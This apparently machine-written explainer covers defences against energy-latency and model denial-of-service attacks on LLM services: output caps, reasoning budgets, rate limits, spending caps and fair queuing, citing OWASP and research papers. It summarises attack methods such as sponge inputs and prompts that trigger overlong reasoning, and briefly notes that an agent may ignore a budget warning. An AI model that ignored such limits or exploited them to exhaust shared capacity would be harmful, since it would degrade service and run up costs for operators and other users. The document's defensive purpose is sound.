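# Defenses against model denial of service and energy-latency attacks in LLM deployments

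## What makes a request expensive and what OWASP advises

An energy-latency attack is an input, or a stream of inputs, meant to make a machine-learning model use far more computation, time or energy than normal. The name comes from a 2020 paper on sponge examples, which are single inputs crafted to maximise the energy or time a model spends on them. When the target is a large language model (LLM) that many people share, security practitioners often call the result model denial of service, because answers slow down or stop for everyone else. An attack can also leave the service running but make it ruinously expensive. Operators can limit what one request may consume, divide capacity among users so that nobody takes too much, and look for requests that behave abnormally. How well these defenses work depends on how a language model uses time and memory.

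### One request from start to finish

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. When a user sends a 500-token question, the server first runs all 500 tokens through the model in a phase called prefill. The graphics processor (GPU) can process them in parallel because the whole question is already available. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. The user's wait up to that point, including any time in a queue, is called the time to first token.

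The second phase is decode, in which the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so each needs its own pass through the model. An answer of 30,000 tokens therefore takes about 30,000 passes. Decode stops when the model produces an end marker or the server cuts it off.

The compute a request will use is hard to predict. An operator can count the input tokens before processing them, but nobody knows the output's length until the model has written it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), notes that the model's own outputs determine the number of tokens, and that an attacker can steer those outputs. A small input can lead to an answer many times longer than usual, possibly up to the operator's configured limit.

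Reasoning models widen the gap because they generate reasoning tokens, often hidden from the user, while working towards an answer. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of these tokens. Reasoning can also overload a service without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation needed for reasoning saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of overlong output. In "overthinking", the text stays on the task and would end normally, but is far longer than necessary. In "unbounded drift", the model strays from the task, typically into a repetitive loop, and may not stop by itself. Loops are easier to detect because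 they leave an obvious trace in the text, while overthinking may look like a thorough answer to a hard question.

### The KV cache

Every decode pass has to look back at the question and at the answer so far. Recomputing all of that for each new token would waste a great deal of work, so the server keeps the intermediate results in GPU memory, as two sets of numbers per token called keys and values. This is the KV cache. It starts out holding the prompt, grows by one token with each decode step, and normally stays in memory until the request ends. Its size follows from the model's design:

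bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Layers are the model's stacked processing stages, and each has its own keys and values. Each layer contains several "heads" that use information from earlier tokens in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value uses 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes of key-value cache per token, so a request that reaches 32,000 tokens needs about 4.7 GB. Many models reduce this memory by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If this model had 32 key-value heads instead of 8, the same request would need nearly 19 GB.

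If the GPU has 40 GB free after loading the model, it has room for about 270 requests of 1,000 tokens each, or for eight of 32,000 tokens.

A longer answer takes more memory and holds it for longer. The 500-token question finishes with about 0.1 GB in the cache if the answer is 200 tokens, and about 4.5 GB if the answer is 30,000 tokens. The second answer is 150 times as long, but its request occupies almost 3,900 times as much memory over time, measured by adding up the cached tokens over every decode step. For a prompt of *p* tokens and an answer of *n*, that sum is roughly *pn* + *n*²/2, so once answers are long it grows with the square of their length.

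In a standard model design, the work of relating every input token to every other grows with the square of the input's length, so a very long prompt can keep a GPU busy for some time before any answer appears. The operator can at least anticipate this load from the prompt's length.

### How one request slows down another

Servers usually process requests in batches, because each decode step has to read the model's weights (its billions of stored parameters) from memory, and one reading can serve dozens of requests with little extra time. In the simplest scheme, all requests in a batch start and end together, so short answers have to wait for the longest one. Continuous batching instead admits a new request as soon as any request in the batch finishes.

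With continuous batching, a very long answer no longer holds up the rest of its batch, but it still occupies a slot and a growing share of the KV cache. When the cache is full, the server has to make new requests wait or interrupt one that is already running. Gu and colleagues list KV-cache capacity among the resources whose use burdens other users as well as the person who sent the request.

An energy-latency attack can do three kinds of harm. It can slow the service for other users. It can also raise the bill for whoever pays for the computation, whether that is the company renting the GPUs or a customer paying a model provider by the token. An attacker may intend this, and running up a victim's usage-based bill, without necessarily taking the service down, is called denial of wallet. Finally, an attack can drain the energy of a device that runs its own model. Gu and colleagues give the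 example of a battery-powered sensor whose model suddenly draws ten times its energy budget, so the battery dies before the sensor's mission ends.

A defense against one of these can be useless against another, or make it worse. Adding GPUs automatically as load rises keeps answers quick but raises the bill. A hard spending cap protects the budget, but once an attacker uses up the budget, legitimate users lose service too. A battery-powered sensor may have no other users and no bill, so fair sharing and spending caps don't help there, and the useful defense is to limit the work that each input can cause.

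Gu and colleagues argue that the damage from a given increase depends on the system around the model, for example how much spare capacity it has, whether existing limits cap the effect, whether queues let it build up, and what happens when an answer comes late. Ten times the usual output might pass unnoticed on a half-idle server but cause a long queue on a full one.

### Why defenses against floods are not enough

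A classical network denial-of-service attack uses up bandwidth, connections or server sockets with oversized requests or a very large number of them. Operators respond by filtering traffic, limiting its rate and keeping spare capacity. An energy-latency attack can work with a single well-formed request of ordinary size, because the amplification happens inside the model. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks in which a small input pushes a hash table or a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) into its slowest behaviour. Filters that check the number and size of requests often let such a request through. The answer may also be good, so a monitor that checks only answer quality may miss the attack.

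A rate limit that counts only requests doesn't account for how many tokens each request generates. For example, a user allowed 60 requests a minute could stay within the limit and generate 12,000 output tokens a minute at 200 per request, or 1.8 million at 30,000 per request.

Attackers can also overwhelm a system's capacity and raise its operating costs by sending huge numbers of normal queries. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this technique as *Excessive Queries* in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Operators therefore need to limit the number of requests, but that limit alone is not enough.

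### What OWASP recommends

The best-known checklist comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes a "Top 10" of security risks for LLM applications. Its 2023 entry on model denial of service, *LLM04*, lists seven preventive measures, which fit fairly well into the three tasks of limiting requests, dividing capacity and detecting abnormal use.

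| Measure in the 2023 entry | Task |
|---|---|
| Validate input against defined limits and filter out malicious content | Limiting requests; the filtering is detection |
| Set strict input limits based on the model's context window | Limiting requests |
| Cap resource use per request or step, so that complex requests run more slowly | Limiting requests |
| Limit queued actions and total actions in a system that reacts to the model's responses | Limiting requests |
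| Enforce rate limits per user or per IP address | Dividing capacity |
| Monitor resource use continuously for abnormal spikes or patterns | Detecting abnormal use |
| Make developers aware of the problem and give them guidelines | Supports all three |

Two of the seven concern input size, and none explicitly calls for a server-enforced limit on the number of tokens a request may generate. This is a serious gap, given how decode works. The context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once, covers input and output together, as OWASP notes. With a 128,000-token window, a 500-token question is within any sensible input limit and leaves room for 127,500 tokens of output. On the 36-layer model above, that request's KV cache could grow to about 19 GB.

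The stated purpose of the cap on "resource use per request" is to make complex requests run more slowly, though the cap could be read as including output. Slowing a request without ending it tends to keep its cache in memory longer. An output cap has to count reasoning tokens where the model produces them, since a limit on the visible answer alone leaves the hidden reasoning unbounded. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction for AI systems in general, between caps on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage and caps on the results that leave it.

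The 2023 entry has no numbers either. OWASP doesn't suggest a maximum input length or number of requests per minute, and it reports no tests of how much a measure helps or how many legitimate users it would block. Operators can use the entry as a checklist, but they will have to look elsewhere for specific limits.

In the next edition, OWASP broadened the entry and renamed it *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. It now treats denial of service as one result of a broader weakness, where an application lets users run the model excessively and without control. The entry also explicitly includes denial of wallet and model theft, in which someone sends enough queries to copy a model's behaviour or to train a rival on its answers. Grouping these makes some sense, because limiting how much one user can extract from a model helps against all of them.

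OWASP's 2025 list has fifteen measures. About six mainly protect the model and its surroundings from theft or intrusion, such as watermarking outputs and hiding the detailed probabilities behind each token. These do little for a server that is short of memory. The rest keep most of the 2023 advice and add to it. OWASP now includes timeouts to limit requests. To divide capacity, it adds user quotas, load balancing, dynamic allocation so that no single user or request takes too much, and "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of the service working under heavy load instead of letting all of it fail. For detection, it adds logging, training models to recognise hostile queries, and scanning output for known "glitch tokens", which can make a model behave erratically.

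The 2025 entry still includes no explicit output cap and no thresholds. The closest it comes to a cap is a timeout, which limits time rather than tokens. Each token takes longer on a busy server, so the same timeout can let a very long answer through when traffic is light and cut off an ordinary one when traffic is heavy.

OWASP (2026) released a newer edition of its LLM Top 10 in early August 2026. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, which OWASP attributed to the resources and costs involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The rank is only weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Three-quarters of the weight comes from a vote among practitioners, and the rest comes from a set of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*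 (2026).

The change in the advice is more useful to an operator than the change in rank. Invicti, a security company, reports that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation, and that OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient on its own. The entry calls for token-aware cost controls, spending caps and "circuit breakers" on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Counting tokens, unlike counting requests, takes the length of the output into account. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security firm, describes circuit breakers as limits on loops and on recursion depth (how many layers of further tasks one task can start), because an agent can turn one user request into many operations, each with its own cost.

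## Setting limits on a single request or task

The paper that introduced sponge examples, *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), also proposed a simple defense. Before deployment, an operator runs ordinary inputs through the model, measures the time or energy each one takes, and sets a cutoff above the normal range. If a request reaches the cutoff, the server stops working on it and returns an error message. The server doesn't have to recognise an attack, because the cutoff applies to every input.

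Some models need such a cutoff much more than others. On language tasks, sponge examples raised GPU energy use to between 1.1 times the normal level (for judging whether a short sentence is grammatical) and about 31 times (for English-to-German translation). They raised it by only 1–3% on image models, because these models usually resize every image to the same dimensions and then carry out much the same operations. Translations vary in length. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Shumailov and colleagues warn that ordinary rate limits don't protect against such inputs.

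"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" says a per-request cutoff should be enough in many cases where the threat is a drained battery. In a self-driving car, getting an error message in place of a view of the road is dangerous, so the paper recommends designing for the worst case and adding a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane. For a chat service, the main drawback is that some legitimate users with unusually long requests will lose their answers, and how many depends on where the operator sets the cutoff.

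### Why operators count tokens and time

Energy is hard to measure for one request, although it seems the natural unit for a cutoff. Even when processing one input at a time, Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations.

Batching also makes it hard to attribute energy to a single request, because the GPU's power sensor measures the whole chip. If 40 requests share a decode step, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch, and there is no single correct way to divide the energy used by that read. An equal split assigns each request one-fortieth of it, but the same request running alone would be assigned all of it.

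Operators usually count tokens and measure elapsed time. A token count is the same on any hardware and at any load, so users can predict when they will reach a limit. But it only approximates the work done, because later tokens in a long answer take more work than early ones, as each decode pass reads a larger KV cache. Elapsed time includes this extra work, but it also varies with the load from other users.

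### Input limits

An input limit takes the least compute to enforce. Splitting the text into tokens takes very little work and happens before prefill, so the server can reject an overlong request before the GPU starts on it. A legitimate user whose request is rejected finds out immediately and can shorten the text.

The limit should count tokens rather than characters. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a 16-character word that takes 4 tokens when spelled correctly and 7 with a single typo. Other strings of the same length take 16. The count should also include the rest of the model's input, such as the conversation so far, attached documents and the operator's instructions.

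A limit on input length caps the work a request can require during prefill. Part of that work grows with the square of the input length, so lowering the limit from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens cuts that part's maximum by a factor of 16. The limit does not restrict output length.

### Output caps

An output cap ends decode after a fixed number of tokens, and so also limits the number of passes through the model.

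Limiting output doesn't always reduce computation. Gu and colleagues describe a test on an object detector in which a limit of 10 reported objects cut the number reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But the detector applied the limit only after filtering all the candidate objects, so the test didn't show that filtering took less computation. Similarly, an output cap doesn't limit prefill. A server that receives a 100,000-token prompt with an output cap of one token still has to process the whole prompt before the cap can take effect. A service therefore needs both an input limit and an output cap.

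An attacker can learn to evade a detector, but Gu and colleagues point out that a cap can't be bypassed this way, because it doesn't depend on telling attacks from normal requests. A cap also cuts off legitimate users' answers when they run past the limit.

A cap can be so high that it offers little protection. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had output limits of 500–600 tokens. By comparison, for five language pairs in a collection of United Nations documents, the median translation length was 24 to 42 tokens, and the longest translation was 180. Developers had set these high limits mainly to stop models stuck in endless loops. In one case, a one-character change to the input raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

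Chen and colleagues argue that a small cap is impractical because a cap of 42 tokens, the median for Chinese to Russian, would leave at least half the translations incomplete. That is a good argument against a cap at the median, but it is weak against a cap of, say, 200. In their data, 180 tokens, about a third of the usual limit, would have been enough for every Chinese-to-Russian translation. An operator could also tie the cap to the length of the source text, since no French-to-English translation was more than three times as long as its source. A cap for chat is harder to set, because a ten-word question may need a one-line answer or a long computer program.

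### Choosing a cap

Suppose the median answer on a chat service is 300 tokens long and the 99th percentile is 2,000. A cap of 32,000 tokens lets one request generate 107 times the median. A cap of 2,000 reduces this to 6.7 times but cuts off 1% of legitimate answers, or 1,000 a day if the service handles 100,000 requests a day.

The difference in memory is much larger. Cache use over time is roughly *pn* + *n*²/2, where *p* is the prompt length and *n* is the answer length in tokens. The figures below assume a 500-token prompt and an answer as long as the cap allows.

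| Output cap | Largest output, relative to the median | Cache use over time, relative to the median | Legitimate answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 6.7 times | 15 times | 1% |
| 4,000 tokens | 13 times | 51 times | Under 1% |
| 32,000 tokens | 107 times | 2,700 times | Probably very few |

Raising the cap from 2,000 to 4,000 might allow most of the answers that would have been cut off to finish, or hardly any of them. The operator can't tell which from the 99th percentile of answer length alone, and also needs a higher percentile, such as the 99.9th.

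The 1% also isn't a random sample of users. Gu and colleagues warn that caps disproportionately affect difficult but valid requests. Someone who uses the service to write code might reach the cap every day, while most people never notice it. Separate caps for different tasks can help, for example 500 tokens for short summaries and 8,000 for code.

Operators should measure output lengths before they introduce a cap, because afterwards they can't tell how long the interrupted answers would have been. They can still track the share of requests that reach the cap, and a sudden rise in that share means that either usage has changed or someone is attacking the service.

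### Reasoning budgets and the cost of truncation

When a cap interrupts an ordinary answer, the user still has the first part. A reasoning model writes its answer after its reasoning, so a cap may stop it before it has written any of the answer.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) includes a measurement of this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with one limit covering both the reasoning and the answer. At 512 tokens, responses that finished naturally were correct 99.0% of the time, and truncated ones 31.8%. At 128 tokens, almost none of the truncated responses contained an answer. If the limit truncates a share *ρ* of requests, the overall accuracy is

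(1 − *ρ*) × accuracy when finished + *ρ* × accuracy when truncated

With the 512-token figures, truncating 20% of requests would give an accuracy of about 86%. Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because problems that need more reasoning also tend to be harder.

A low limit can greatly reduce accuracy on harder problems. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering a small Qwen model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 truncated 93.3% of its attempts and cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Nearly every attempt at the competition problems in the test reached the limit.

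A separate reasoning budget can prevent some of this damage. The server ends the reasoning early, while tokens remain for the answer, and makes the model answer with what it has so far. The output cap should still cover both the reasoning and the answer.

Longer reasoning is also often less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several attempts by the same model at the same question. On maths benchmarks, choosing the shortest attempt instead of a random one raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks. The comparison leaves out attempts that never finished, many of which were stuck in endless loops. A cap may therefore often stop unproductive reasoning, but it also applies to questions that need more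 steps.

*An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models and found that the best model size and prompt style changed with the output limit. An operator who lowers the limit should therefore compare models again.

### Softer ways to shorten reasoning

Fewer legitimate requests reach the hard limit if the model's reasoning is shorter to begin with. Operators can stop the reasoning when a statistical test suggests that more won't help, train the model to be brief, or ask for brevity in the prompt. Each method offers a weaker guarantee than the one before it.

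Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use a statistical test. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, their system measures the model's confidence in its current answer. It stops the reasoning if confidence passes an upper threshold, and also if confidence drops below a lower threshold that rises as the model uses more tokens. If *w* is the number of tokens used so far and *B* is the full budget, the lower threshold is

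*l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(*w* − *sB*)))

This is an S-shaped curve from *l* to *u*, where *c* controls how steeply it rises and *s* controls when. The lower threshold saves tokens on problems that the model is unlikely to solve.

The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, where an error can be stopping with a wrong answer or giving up on a problem that the model would have solved. The system then sets the thresholds using problems with known answers, and adds a safety margin because the number of these problems is limited. Wang and colleagues tested this with 50 calibration problems, repeated over 40 random splits of the data. The error rate on new problems consistently stayed below the target with the margin, but exceeded it in many runs without the margin.

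This guarantee covers errors and doesn't cap computation. It also holds only if new requests resemble the calibration problems, and an attacker can send ones that don't. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on short problems and tested on long ones, the lower threshold became less reliable. Switching between maths and science, the only two subjects they tested, didn't cause this problem. With the upper threshold alone, many unsolvable problems ran to the maximum budget, so the system still needs a hard limit. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a method that starts from a hard token budget and uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to show or withhold the answer.

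Training can shorten reasoning with little loss of accuracy. In *CoT-Valve*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025) add a small set of trained weights, and applying them more strongly makes the reasoning shorter. On GSM8K, the average length fell from 741 to 225 tokens while accuracy barely changed, from 95.07% to 94.92%. On the harder AIME competition problems, it fell from 6,827 to 4,629 tokens, with one additional wrong answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* directly compares training with truncation. Models trained to use about 2,000 tokens stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy, whereas the hard cap at a similar length had lowered it by 30 points.

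Training a model to be too brief hurts its accuracy. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a 512-token training target roughly halved reasoning length, but accuracy on calculation-heavy decisions was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% when training didn't penalise length. Without the penalty, however, about a third of attempts were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens.

Asking the model in the prompt to limit its token use is the easiest method to try and the least reliable. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang et al., 2024) presents TALE, which estimates how many tokens a question needs and asks the model to use fewer than that. It cut token use by 67% on average, with less than a 3% drop in accuracy. But tightening the budget further can increase token use. In one example, the model used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. *Inference for Reasoning Models*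 (2026) reports a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, which used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024.

An earlier method, Concise CoT, tells the model to be concise and shows it a short worked example. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, found that it shortened answers by 48.7%. GPT-4 lost no significant accuracy, but GPT-3.5's accuracy on maths problems fell by 27.69%. The total cost fell by only 22–23% because much of it was for input tokens. Gu and colleagues add that a malicious user may be able to remove or change the instruction.

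| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Output cap | A fixed maximum number of tokens |
| Statistical stopping | Conformal Thinking | A limit on the error rate, with high probability and under certain assumptions |
| Trained brevity | CoT-Valve | None, but reasoning was shorter in tests |
| Prompt instruction | TALE, Concise CoT | None, and the model may ignore it |

The ranking, which follows Gu and colleagues, compares the methods' guarantees and is of little help in judging their everyday usefulness. An operator can train a model to keep most answers short and still enforce a hard cap for the rest. The softer methods shouldn't replace the cap, since Gu and colleagues consider them unproven against adaptive attackers.

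### Timeouts

A timeout stops a request after a fixed period. It can catch problems that a token count misses, such as a stalled GPU or an external tool that never responds. Chen and colleagues found no time limit in any of the 1,438 configuration files they collected from translation models, mainly because the right value depends on the hardware.

The number of tokens a timeout allows also depends on how busy the server is. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second at quiet times and 20 at busy ones. A 2,000-token answer then takes 40 seconds at quiet times and 100 at busy ones. A timeout that lets this answer finish at busy times has to be at least 100 seconds, which allows 5,000 tokens at quiet times. Timeouts therefore work better as a generous secondary limit, with an output cap as the main one.

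The timeout should count from when the server begins work on the request. If it includes time in the queue, an attack that lengthens the queue will also make other users' requests time out. The timeout must also cancel the work on the GPU and free the KV cache. If the server only closes the user's connection, the model may keep generating an answer nobody will read.

### Limits on a whole agent task

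Suppose an agent starts with a 1,000-token instruction and calls its model once per step, rereading the full history and writing up to 2,000 tokens each time. After 50 steps, it could have written 100,000 tokens and read 2.5 million, even though no single input was longer than 99,000. Keeping the history in the KV cache avoids much of the repeated work but takes up memory between steps. If each step can also start another 50-step task, those tasks could add 2,500 steps.

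Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every separate limit and still overload the whole system. In their example from video tracking, a defense called TrackShield limits how many objects enter the stage that matches objects between frames. That limit held in a test with a different tracker, but the tracker also had to identify each object by its appearance before matching, which took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

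An agent task needs one budget shared by all its model calls and subtasks. A token limit covers the model's own work, a limit on tool calls covers outside costs such as paid searches, and a limit on steps stops an agent that keeps repeating an action that uses few resources. Zhang and colleagues note that agents which operate a computer may leave background processes running with no clear end. These limits can miss such processes, which can keep consuming resources without using any tokens, so the server should shut them down when the task ends.

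Stopping an agent partway can be worse than cutting off an answer, because it might leave files half-edited after the user has paid for most of the work. The server can warn the agent when its budget is running low, so it can save its progress or ask the user to approve more. The agent may ignore this warning, like any other prompt instruction, so the server still has to enforce the budget.

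## Dividing capacity among users

An output cap limits the length of each answer, but a single user can still send thousands of requests, so operators also limit how much each user can consume. A rate limit caps requests or tokens per short interval, usually a minute. A quota caps total use over a longer period, such as a month.

### How a token bucket works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is an algorithm called a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits, not pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. Each user has a bucket that holds at most *B* credits and refills at *R* credits per second. Every request costs credits, and the server refuses a request if the bucket holds too few. In any period of *W* seconds, a user can spend at most

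*B* + *R* × *W*

credits. If each request costs one credit, *B* is 10 and *R* is 1, a user who has been idle can send ten requests at once and then one a second, or at most 70 in the first minute.

The refill rate controls long-run use, and the bucket size controls bursts. A counter that resets every minute controls bursts less well because, with a limit of 60, it can admit 60 requests just before the reset and 60 more just after.

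A small bucket can inconvenience honest users. Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation for its Claude models warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request per second. A program that sends ten requests at once could then get errors even if it sends nothing else that minute.

An operator can start from normal traffic when choosing the settings. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which devices send difficult images to a shared cloud model. They set the refill rate at 1.5 times the average honest user's rate, then looked for the smallest bucket that refused fewer than 1.5% of logged-in users' requests without an attack. Five credits were enough, while a bucket of four refused 2.8%.

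### What to count

| Limit | What it controls | Main gap | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Floods of requests | Ignores the length of each answer | Blocks many small, cheap requests |
| Tokens per minute | Work over time | Output length is unknown at the start | Slows down long answers and documents |
| Concurrent requests | Requests in memory at once | Allows steady heavy use | Slows down large parallel jobs |
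| Spending | The bill | Doesn't keep the service fast | Can stop the service completely |

A limit on requests alone does not control how many tokens those requests use. The 60 requests a minute in the earlier example would produce 30,000 tokens at 500 tokens each, but could produce up to 1.92 million with an output cap of 32,000 tokens. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked their own service, which ran on 16 GPUs. Five requests a minute made responses up to 100 times slower and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

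Major providers now count tokens as well. Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Its lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A user whose answers average 300 tokens would reach the output limit first, after about 1,330 requests. Amazon Web Services has dropped request limits for some models on Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, and uses only token limits for them, according to its *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

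Output tokens should usually count for more of a user's allowance than input tokens, because the model generates them one at a time. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, where each output token uses five tokens of the allowance. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens therefore counts as 1,500, although AWS bills for only 1,100.

Neither kind of limit directly controls memory. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and a 32,000-token answer takes almost 11 minutes. A user who sends one request a second would have about 10 short answers in progress at a time, or 640 long ones. A limit on concurrent requests caps this number. The GPU in the earlier example, with 40 GB free for the KV cache, has room for eight requests of 32,000 tokens. One user could fill it with eight such requests,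 but a limit of two per user would leave three-quarters of the memory for others.

Providers may also limit how quickly traffic grows. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Faster growth can cause errors even when customers are within their other limits. At that pace, a legitimate application's traffic takes about an hour and a half to grow tenfold, which could be a problem during a product launch.

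### Reserving output tokens in advance

Output tokens are hard to limit in advance because the server doesn't know how long an answer will be when it admits the request. Anthropic's output limit counts tokens as the model produces them and ignores "max_tokens", the cap that users can set on their own requests, so honest users lose nothing by setting a high cap. But if 60 requests arrive together, a limit of this kind doesn't block any of them, because none has produced any output yet. Unless the server later stops them, they could generate 1.92 million tokens.

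The alternative is to reserve the maximum at the start and return what the answer doesn't use. *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*, from the data and AI company Databricks, describes a request that caps its answer at 500 tokens. Databricks deducts all 500 from the user's allowance before it admits the request, then returns 150 if the answer takes only 350. If the allowance can't cover the reservation, Databricks refuses the request immediately. AWS also deducts the cap at the start and returns the unused part at the end.

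Suppose a user has an allowance of 120,000 output tokens and sends 60 requests at once, each with a cap of 32,000. The first three reserve 96,000 tokens, the most they can generate together, and the server refuses the fourth because only 24,000 are left. All 60 requests could have generated up to 1.92 million tokens.

The server treats an honest user the same way. If someone sends sixty short questions with the cap left at 32,000 tokens, the server admits three requests and refuses 57, even though all sixty answers would use only 30,000 tokens, a quarter of the allowance. The user can resend the rest as the server returns unused tokens, but the job takes longer. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, all sixty would fit at once.

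If a user doesn't set an output cap, AWS reserves the model's maximum output, which can be 64,000 tokens, so only one request at a time would fit in the allowance above. A lower default avoids this but can cut answers short. Databricks, for example, stops Claude Sonnet 4's answers at 1,000 tokens by default.

Reasoning models make it harder to choose a tight cap. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* advises against a cap much larger than the request needs, but the cap also has to leave room for hidden reasoning tokens, and users can't easily predict how many a question will take.

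### Spending caps and denial of wallet

A spending cap stops a denial-of-wallet attack from running all month, whereas rate limits only slow it down. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on its three standard tiers. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the next month or until Anthropic raises the limit. Customers can also set a lower cap.

A spending alert is much weaker than a hard limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue after an alert but fail once a hard limit takes effect. An alert sent at 3 a.m. may do little good if nobody reads it until morning. Even a hard limit has a short delay, so the final bill can slightly exceed it.

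Google also limits how much customers of its Gemini models can spend every ten minutes, to $10, $50 or $200 depending on their tier. At the $10 limit, an attacker would need more than eight hours to spend $500, which gives the customer time to notice.

A short-term limit also reduces the damage from slow enforcement. Google's monthly caps for individual projects take about ten minutes to take effect, and customers pay for any usage in the meantime, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. With a limit of $10 every ten minutes, the extra charge should be about $10, but on the highest tier it could be $200. The article also mentions a developer whose charges reportedly grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer had deleted all the account's access keys. This second-hand report doesn't establish that an attacker was responsible.

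If a whole company shares a single cap, one runaway program can use all of it and block everyone else. Anthropic lets customers divide their limits among workspaces. In its example, a company with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, so that workspace can't use the other 10,000.

Companies that build applications on these models also have to divide capacity among their own users. OpenAI applies its limits to organizations and projects, not to the individual users of a customer's application, so if one user uses up the allowance, everyone else's requests fail. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with either a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. For example, an application with a monthly budget of $500 could cap each user at $5 a month, or 1% of the budget.

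### Fair queuing

Rate limits can refuse requests even when the server is idle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) that this wastes expensive GPUs. Without limits, however, one user's thousand requests could delay everyone behind them, because most servers handle requests in order of arrival.

Fair queuing lets users take idle capacity without pushing others aside. When several people have requests waiting, the server next serves whoever has received the least so far. Counting requests would be unfair, since a user whose requests have 2,000 tokens each would get ten times as much work done as one whose requests have 200. Sheng and colleagues count tokens instead, with a method called the Virtual Token Counter:

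1. Every user has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When there is room for another request, the server picks the waiting user with the lowest counter and admits that user's oldest request. It adds the number of input tokens, multiplied by a weight *w*ₚ, to the counter.
3. After each decode step, it adds a higher weight, *w*_q, for every output token it has just generated for that user.
4. When a user with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the server raises that user's counter to at least the lowest counter among the users already waiting.

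The server updates a user's counter as the model generates each token, so it doesn't need the answer's length in advance. The fourth step prevents users from saving up credit. Without it, someone who had been away for a week could return with a very low counter and take over the server until that counter caught up.

Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the service can become. If two users both have requests waiting throughout some period, the weighted number of tokens they receive differs by at most

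2 × max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*)

where *L* is the longest allowed input and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. The limit is the same whether the users compete for a minute or a day. They also prove that no scheduler can guarantee less than half this difference if it always fills available memory and never interrupts a running request.

This guarantee is strong over a long period but weak over a few minutes. On a GPU with room for 270,000 tokens, one user could get ahead by 540,000 output tokens. If the GPU generates 2,000 tokens a second in total, that lead equals four and a half minutes of its output.

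Adding the method to an existing server took about 100 lines of code. In tests with artificial traffic and with records from the public site Chatbot Arena, each alternative failed on at least one workload. Operators can give paying customers a larger share of capacity by making those customers' counters rise more slowly.

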